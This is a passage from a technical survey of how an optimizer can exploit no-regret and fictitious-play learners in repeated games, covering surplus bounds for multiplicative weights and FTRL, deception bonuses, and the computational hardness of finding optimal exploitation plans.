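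Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require randomization, partly because it may be unavailable and partly because minimizing regret can lower an agent's reward. In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes the first option. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more.

| Agent | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first option | 3/4 | 1/4 |
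| Always takes the second option | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent with no regret earns a third as much. Like a learner that defects against tit-for-tat, it mistakenly treats payoffs as fixed when they depend on how it chooses.

### Total gain and average gain

These standards differ from no-regret learning in who tests the agent, how much the tester can compute, and how much it has to gain.

| Standard | Who tests the agent | Limit on the tester's computation | What counts as failure |
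|---|---|---|---|
| No Dutch book or money pump | A bookmaker or trader | None | Any sure loss |
| Logical induction | A trader at the listed prices | Polynomial time | Unlimited total gain at limited risk |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A hypothesis with a promised reward | Depends on the chosen class | Average overestimation, or rejecting a hypothesis whose total record isn't bad enough |
| No external regret | An opponent who chooses the learner's payoffs | None | Average regret that doesn't go to zero |

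A criterion based on total gain is stricter than one based on average gain. At prices of 1 − 1/n, the trader's total gain grows without limit while its average gain goes to zero, so the market would count as unexploitable under a criterion based on averages. A no-regret learner's total regret may also grow without limit, and a trader that could gain that much at limited risk would exploit the market.

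But the no-regret guarantee is stronger in other ways, so neither guarantee implies the other. It holds against opponents with unlimited computing power, and a single bound covers all of them at each horizon. It also allows the opponent to choose what the learner's actions earn, whereas a trader's orders don't affect which sentences are true.

The theory of bounded inductive rationality tests hypotheses by totals but the agent's own estimates by an average, so an agent can meet its conditions while its total loss grows without limit. Suppose an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 0 in every round, always estimates 1, and takes 0 only in rounds whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). No hypothesis's promised reward can exceed 1, and the agent's average overestimation goes to zero, so it meets both conditions. Yet it has lost 1,000 units after a million rounds, and the total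 keeps growing. The theory's immunity to money extraction therefore means only that the loss per round goes to zero.

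## What can be extracted in finite time, and how hard it is to compute

Even if a learner's loss per round goes to zero, its total loss can be large by the time a game ends. In matching pennies, it is easy to calculate how much an optimizer can take from a learner that runs multiplicative weights.

As before, the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Its learning rate is a constant η. In round 1 it has no record to go on and flips a fair coin, so neither player expects to gain. Suppose the optimizer shows tails. Tails would have earned the learner 1 and heads −1, so in round 2 the learner shows tails with probability e^η/(e^η + e^(−η)). The optimizer now shows heads, which wins against tails and loses against heads. Its expected gain is

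(e^η − e^(−η)) / (e^η + e^(−η)) = tanh(η).

Heads and tails are then tied again, and the optimizer repeats the two moves. It gains tanh(η) every second round, or tanh(η)·T/2 in total. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives this example and proves an upper limit on the gain, which here is ηT/2. With η = 0.1 and T = 10,000, alternating gains 498, close to the limit of 500.

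| Rounds | Total with η = 0.1 | Average per round | Total with η = 1/√T | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 498 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 49,834 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.0005 |

With a fixed learning rate η, the optimizer's average surplus never falls. It approaches zero only if η shrinks as T grows, and even then the total surplus keeps growing.

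### The cost of learning slowly

A very small η isn't safe either. Suppose the learner in another zero-sum game can choose Safe, where both players get 0, or Costly, where it loses 1 to the optimizer. The optimizer has only one action, and the value of the game is 0. Multiplicative weights starts by choosing Costly half the time, and the smaller η is, the longer it takes to shift to Safe.

| Learning rate | Surplus in matching pennies, 10,000 rounds | Surplus in the Safe/Costly game, 10,000 rounds |
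|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 498 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 693 |

Assos and colleagues separate the two effects by first studying replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights. This learner adjusts at every instant instead of once per round. If S(b) is the total that action b would have earned so far, the quantity

(1/η) ln Σ_b exp(η S(b))

always rises at exactly the rate at which the learner is being paid. In a zero-sum game, the learner's payoff is the optimizer's loss, so the optimizer's total depends only on where this quantity starts and ends. If the learner has m actions and x̄ is the optimizer's average strategy, the total is

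[ln m − ln Σ_b exp(−ηT·u_O(x̄, b))] / η.

The order of the optimizer's moves makes no difference, so it loses nothing by playing the same mixed strategy throughout. In matching pennies, alternating between moves earns nothing against this learner. Alternating works against multiplicative weights only because that learner can't react until the next round.

Assos and colleagues show that the optimizer's surplus against replicator dynamics is at most (ln m)/η. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the one-round delay adds at most ηT/2. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when η = √(2 ln m/T). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this gives a learning rate of about 0.012 and a surplus of at most 118 units in any game with payoffs in that range.

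### Other regularizers

Multiplicative weights belongs to the follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) family of algorithms, which differ in the penalty, or regularizer, they use. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* that both kinds of surplus exist throughout the family.

If the optimizer plays a fixed minimax strategy, its surplus is of order N/η, where N is the number of the learner's actions that are not best responses to that strategy. N is 1 in the Safe/Costly game. In matching pennies, the minimax strategy is to flip a fair coin, and both of the learner's actions are best responses to it, so N is 0 and the optimizer gains no surplus by playing it.

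"Of order N/η" leaves out factors that depend on the game and can be large. For multiplicative weights, the formula above gives a long-run surplus of ln(m/k)/η if k of the m actions are best responses. With one best response, going from ten actions to a hundred makes N eleven times as large but only doubles the surplus, from 2.3/η to 4.6/η.

The optimizer can also alternate between two strategies that average to its minimax strategy, each making the learner prefer a different best response. This earns a surplus of order ηT. The optimizer can use either this plan or the fixed one without knowing the learner's regularizer.

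Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the alternating plan works in most random games. If the payoffs in an n × m game are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the plan succeeds with probability at least

1 − n!m!/(n + m − 1)! − 1/(nm).

The first term subtracted is the chance that the game has an equilibrium in pure actions, which may leave the learner with only one best response and so nothing to switch between. When each player has ten actions, the plan succeeds in at least 98.9% of games. But the guaranteed surplus is only ηT divided by 2M(nm)⁶, where M measures how sharply the penalty curves. For multiplicative weights with η = 0.01 in a ten-action game, that comes to less than 10⁻¹¹ units over 10,000 rounds. The theorem shows that the surplus grows in proportion to ηT but gives almost no indication of its size, which can be much larger, as the matching-pennies calculation shows.

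The regularizer also determines whether the learner ever drops a bad action completely. A regularizer is steep if its slope becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. The entropy penalty behind multiplicative weights is steep, so the learner always gives every action some probability. A penalty on the squares of the probabilities is not steep, and a learner that uses it stops playing bad actions entirely after a finite time.

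In the Safe/Costly game with η = 0.01, a learner using the squared penalty plays Costly with probability (1 − 0.01t)/2 after t rounds. This probability reaches zero after 100 rounds, when the optimizer has earned about 25 units and can earn no more. Against multiplicative weights, the optimizer earns about 38 units in the same 100 rounds and another 31 afterwards, in ever smaller amounts. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the same η means different things under different penalties, but the optimizer's earnings stop completely only under the squared penalty.

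Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis define a "price of best response" to compare how vulnerable regularizers are. This is the smallest surplus a learner must give up against the worst-case optimizer and game to bring its strategy within ε of a best response, when it can choose its learning rate and the number of rounds. As ε shrinks, it stays bounded for the squared penalty but grows in proportion to ln(1/ε) for the entropy penalty.

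The Safe/Costly game suggests why. Multiplicative weights needs ηt to be about ln(1/ε) to bring the probability of Costly down to ε, while the squared penalty brings it to zero once ηt reaches 1. An alternating optimizer in a game like matching pennies can earn on the order of ηt in t rounds, so a multiplicative-weights learner that must reach a smaller ε is exposed to a larger loss. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis conclude that entropy is "infinitely" exploitable in the limit, but this exposure grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.000001 triples the logarithm, from 4.6 to 13.8.

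### Noise and decaying learning rates

These results assume that the learner sees exact payoffs and keeps η constant. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) drops both assumptions. Its learner adds a random error to its scores before choosing, as an advertising platform would if it had to estimate click rates from a sample. The learning rate η_t falls over time, for instance as 1/√t, so the learner needn't know how long the game will last. The optimizer knows the learner's rule but never sees the errors.

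Even without noise, a falling learning rate changes which attack is worthwhile. The table compares a constant rate of 0.01 with a rate of 1/√t, which falls to 0.01 in the last of 10,000 rounds.

| Surplus over 10,000 rounds | Constant η = 0.01 | η_t = 1/√t |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/Costly game | 70 | 2.2 |
| Matching pennies, alternating optimizer | 50 | 99 |

The learner with the falling rate adjusts quickly at first, so it soon abandons Costly but is also easier to lead back and forth. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a general version of both effects that allows for noise. Under conditions that limit how long the learner keeps playing bad actions and how large the errors are, a fixed strategy that doesn't depend on T earns at most a constant surplus. An alternating optimizer still earns a surplus at least on the order of η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T, if the learner stays responsive enough to small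 changes in its scores.

They also describe a third kind of attack, which needs neither bad actions nor alternation. Suppose the stake in matching pennies is 0.9 when the learner shows heads and 0.1 when it shows tails. The learner's minimax strategy is to show heads 10% of the time. But if the optimizer flips a fair coin, heads and tails are equally good for the learner, so multiplicative weights keeps choosing heads half the time.

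An optimizer that showed only tails would win 0.4 per round at first, but less once the learner adapted. It earns more by favoring tails only slightly. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, its best fixed strategy is to show tails 51.1% of the time. The learner then changes so slowly that it reaches its minimax strategy only in the last round, and the optimizer collects about 37 units by then. A longer game requires a smaller bias toward tails, so this strategy depends on T and the limit on fixed strategies doesn't apply.

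With noise, the learner may settle on a different mixture each time. The optimizer can't see which, so only the average over the noise matters to it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if some strategy earns more than the value of the game against this average mixture, the optimizer can get a surplus of at least order 1/η_T. With a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, this bound grows as √T, as it does without noise. Their theorem covers noise with mean zero and finite variance, whether it is drawn anew each round or builds up from independent steps.

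Accumulated noise can limit the alternating attack. The sum of t independent errors grows like √t, so if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√t, the errors come to dominate the learner's choice. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the learner ended up playing nearly pure actions. A learner that strongly favours one action hardly responds to a small change in its scores, so alternating may earn the optimizer less. This protection is accidental, and choosing actions based on noise causes other problems. In general, inaccurate information doesn't protect a learner from an optimizer who knows how it learns.

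### Slow convergence under swap regret

Over T rounds against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer's total payoff can exceed VT by up to C times the learner's swap regret, where V is the optimizer's Stackelberg value per round. The constant C is large when a mistake by the learner lowers its own payoff only a little but raises the optimizer's a lot.

Suppose the learner chooses between Better and Worse. Better always pays it 0.01 more, but Worse pays the optimizer 1 and Better pays the optimizer nothing. A learner that best-responds always picks Better, so V is 0. Since the optimizer gains 1 for every 0.01 the learner loses, C is 100. If the learner runs multiplicative weights with η = 1/√T, the results are as follows:

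| Rounds | Learner's swap regret per round | Optimizer's surplus per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0038 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00069 | 0.069 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000069 | 0.0069 |

After 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret looks negligible, but the learner has played Worse in 38% of them, even though the optimizer did nothing to cause this. A learner with a general guarantee may learn even more slowly. For two actions, the swap-regret bound that Hartline gives rules out playing Worse in every round only once the game is about 55,000 rounds long.

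A learner that knew how little was at stake could use a larger η and stop playing Worse sooner. But it doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs, so it can't tell which of its small mistakes benefit the optimizer.

### The gain from deception

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, call the surplus above the Stackelberg value the optimizer's deception bonus. They define play as honest if the optimizer announces a mixed strategy and sticks to it. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn honestly, so to earn more it must lead the learner to expect one thing and then do another.

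They study learners whose choices depend only on how often the optimizer has played each action, in particular fictitious play, which they call empirical risk minimization. If the learner has an action that is best whatever the optimizer does, the bonus is zero. In other games it is large. One example is matching pennies with a third option for the learner, Pass, which pays the optimizer nothing and the learner a tiny amount. An honest optimizer earns 0, because the learner either passes or wins. If the optimizer instead alternates between heads and tails, the learner passes whenever the two counts are tied and guesses wrong whenever they are not. The optimizer then wins about every second round, which earns it about 5,000 units in 10,000 rounds.

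A single trap can also win the optimizer an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose the optimizer has an action that wins B against Pass, where B can be any size. It can play heads and tails once each, wait for the learner to pass, and collect B. The learner will then never pass again.

An optimizer can sometimes earn more by giving up its payoff in some rounds than by always choosing the best reply to the learner's next move. In another of their games, always choosing the best reply earns 1 per round. If the optimizer instead gives up every other round to make the learner favor the wrong action again, it earns B in each of the remaining rounds, or 5 per round on average if B is 10.

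Ahmadi and colleagues also build games that require extremely long preparation. The optimizer has k preparatory actions, each tied to a different prime number, and the learner makes the mistake worth B only when every score in a set is exactly zero. This requires the optimizer to play each preparatory action a precise number of times, and these numbers grow with the product of the primes. No plan earns anything before this preparation is complete. With 2, 3 and 5, it takes 31 rounds. With the first ten primes, it takes about 9.9 billion, although the optimizer has only eleven actions and the learner nineteen.

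### Computing the optimizer's best plan

Measuring a learner's exploitability exactly requires knowing the most an optimizer could earn. In a zero-sum game against replicator dynamics, a computer can find this maximum efficiently because the optimizer's best plan is a fixed mixture of actions, and the formula for its total earnings has no lower local maxima where a search could get stuck. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that Assos and colleagues had underestimated the running time, which for a given learning rate grows with the square of the horizon T. The method is still practical for moderate horizons.

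The same mixture does at least as well against multiplicative weights, and if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, it falls short of the best plan by at most ηT/2. This bound is small compared with the total payoff but not with the surplus. In matching pennies with η = 0.01, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 50 units, which equals the entire surplus.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that an even simpler method works against any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. The optimizer plays a pure best response to the learner's current mixture in every round. This earns at least the value of the game each time, and the learner's regret limits how much more any plan could earn. They also show that pure actions suffice for surpluses of order 1/η and ηT, apart from small rounding losses. These plans give good lower bounds on exploitability,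 but not its exact value.

The problem is much harder in general-sum games. The results below concern NP-hard problems, for which almost all computer scientists believe there is no fast general method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Assos and colleagues prove the first such result for fictitious play by turning a well-known puzzle into a game. The puzzle asks whether a map of one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. In the game, each of the optimizer's actions is a road and each of the learner's main actions is a town:

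1. When the optimizer plays a road, the town at its end becomes the learner's favourite action.
2. The optimizer earns 1 only if it plays a road that leaves the learner's current town, so it has to trace a connected route.
3. Each town also has an alarm action, which gains 0.85 whenever the optimizer leaves that town. One departure isn't enough to make the alarm the learner's favourite, since the current town has a score of about 1. A second departure raises it to 1.7, and the learner switches to the alarm, against which the optimizer earns nothing.

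With 100 towns and 101 rounds, the optimizer can earn 101 if the round trip exists and at most 100 if it doesn't. A fast method for finding the best plan would therefore solve the puzzle. The example doesn't rule out a fast method that comes within one unit of the best total, which would be good enough for most purposes.

Later results close that gap. As Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis report, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved in 2025 that a fast method can't come within a fixed amount per round of the best plan against multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to every deterministic mean-based learner whose parameter γ shrinks at least as fast as some small power of T. They show that the problem remains hard even when the optimizer's task is made easier by letting it use mixed strategies while comparing it only with the best sequence of pure actions.

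The proof uses a graph in which the optimizer must spend rounds activating a point before it can earn from it. Alarm actions cut its earnings if it activates two connected points, so its best plan corresponds to a large set of points with no connections among them. Finding such a set is hard even approximately, because no fast method can always distinguish a graph with a large unconnected set from one whose largest unconnected set is 128 times smaller.

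Rank-1 games are close to zero-sum: the sum of the two players' payoffs in each cell is a number for the row times a number for the column. Fast methods exist for finding a Nash equilibrium in these games, but *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) proves that it is NP-hard to compute the optimizer's best total payoff against replicator dynamics to within 0.1, even if the optimizer must play a fixed mixture. Overman developed the main argument with help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports having verified the proof.

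The 0.1 is a strict requirement because the best total is between about 1,700 and 3,300 in the games that Overman constructs from a graph with 100 points. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a fast method that always comes within 1% of the best plan.

Timing also begins to matter in rank-1 games. In one of Overman's examples, the optimizer's first action earns nothing but leads the learner to choose its second column, and the optimizer's second action earns 1 whenever the learner chooses that column. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 units of time, the best plan is to play the first action for about 455 units and then switch permanently to the second, which earns about 9,445. The best fixed mixture of the two earns about 8,400. When each player has only two actions, the best plan in a rank-1 game never requires more than one switch.

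Ahmadi and colleagues prove that when the learner uses fictitious play, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimizer's best total, even in zero-sum games. The easy method for zero-sum games doesn't apply here because it requires a no-regret learner, which fictitious play is not.

| Learner | Games | What no fast method can guarantee, if P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | General-sum | The exact best total |
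| Fictitious play | Zero-sum | Any fixed fraction of the best total, or coming within T^α of it for any α between 0 and 1 |
| Multiplicative weights | General-sum | Coming within cT of the best total, for some constant c > 0 |
| Any deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough | General-sum | Coming within cT of the best total from pure actions, even with mixed strategies |
| Replicator dynamics | Rank-1 | The best total to within 0.1, even among fixed strategies |

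All these results assume the optimizer fully knows the game and the learner. Against some mean-based learners, an optimizer that has to discover how the learner behaves can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of its actions just to find a nearly optimal commitment, according to a 2023 result cited in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper shows that an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number in a large class of games. A copy of the learner's code would be such a simulator, so keeping the code secret may slow an attacker down considerably.

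Relying on a simulator is risky for the optimizer if the simulator might be wrong. Handina and colleagues study a related case, where the optimizer has a predicted payoff table. They prove that the optimizer can't in general both get close to its Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and guarantee itself low regret when the prediction is bad.

### Failed attacks and hard problems

No fast method can find the optimizer's best plan in general, so someone testing a learner usually has to try out attacks and measure what they earn. As with trained exploiters, a successful attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, while a failed one is weak evidence of safety. In the game built on the first ten primes, a tester could run every possible attack for nine billion rounds and earn nothing, even though a longer attack could make the learner lose any amount. For mean-based learners, the hardness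 theorem implies that any fast search for attacks will, in some games, find only attacks that earn less than the best one by a fixed amount per round.

NP-hardness does not guarantee that a particular learner is hard to exploit, because it describes the worst games in a family whose size grows without limit, and the learner may face a small or simple game. If the optimizer has two actions and the learner uses fictitious play, the learner's next action depends only on how often the optimizer has played each action. Over 10,000 rounds there are only about 50 million combinations of these counts, and a program can work backwards through them to find the optimizer's exact best plan. With ten actions, the last round alone has about 10³⁰ combinations.

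An attacker also doesn't need the best plan. Alternating between heads and tails takes no computation and gets 498 of the 500 units available. Even in the hard games, the theorems only rule out getting close to the optimum, and an attack that falls well short of it may still be very profitable.

A proven upper bound on a learner's losses doesn't depend on how hard attacks are to find. In a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, a multiplicative-weights learner with two actions and a learning rate of 0.012 loses at most 118 units more than the game's total value over 10,000 rounds, even to an optimizer with unlimited computing power.
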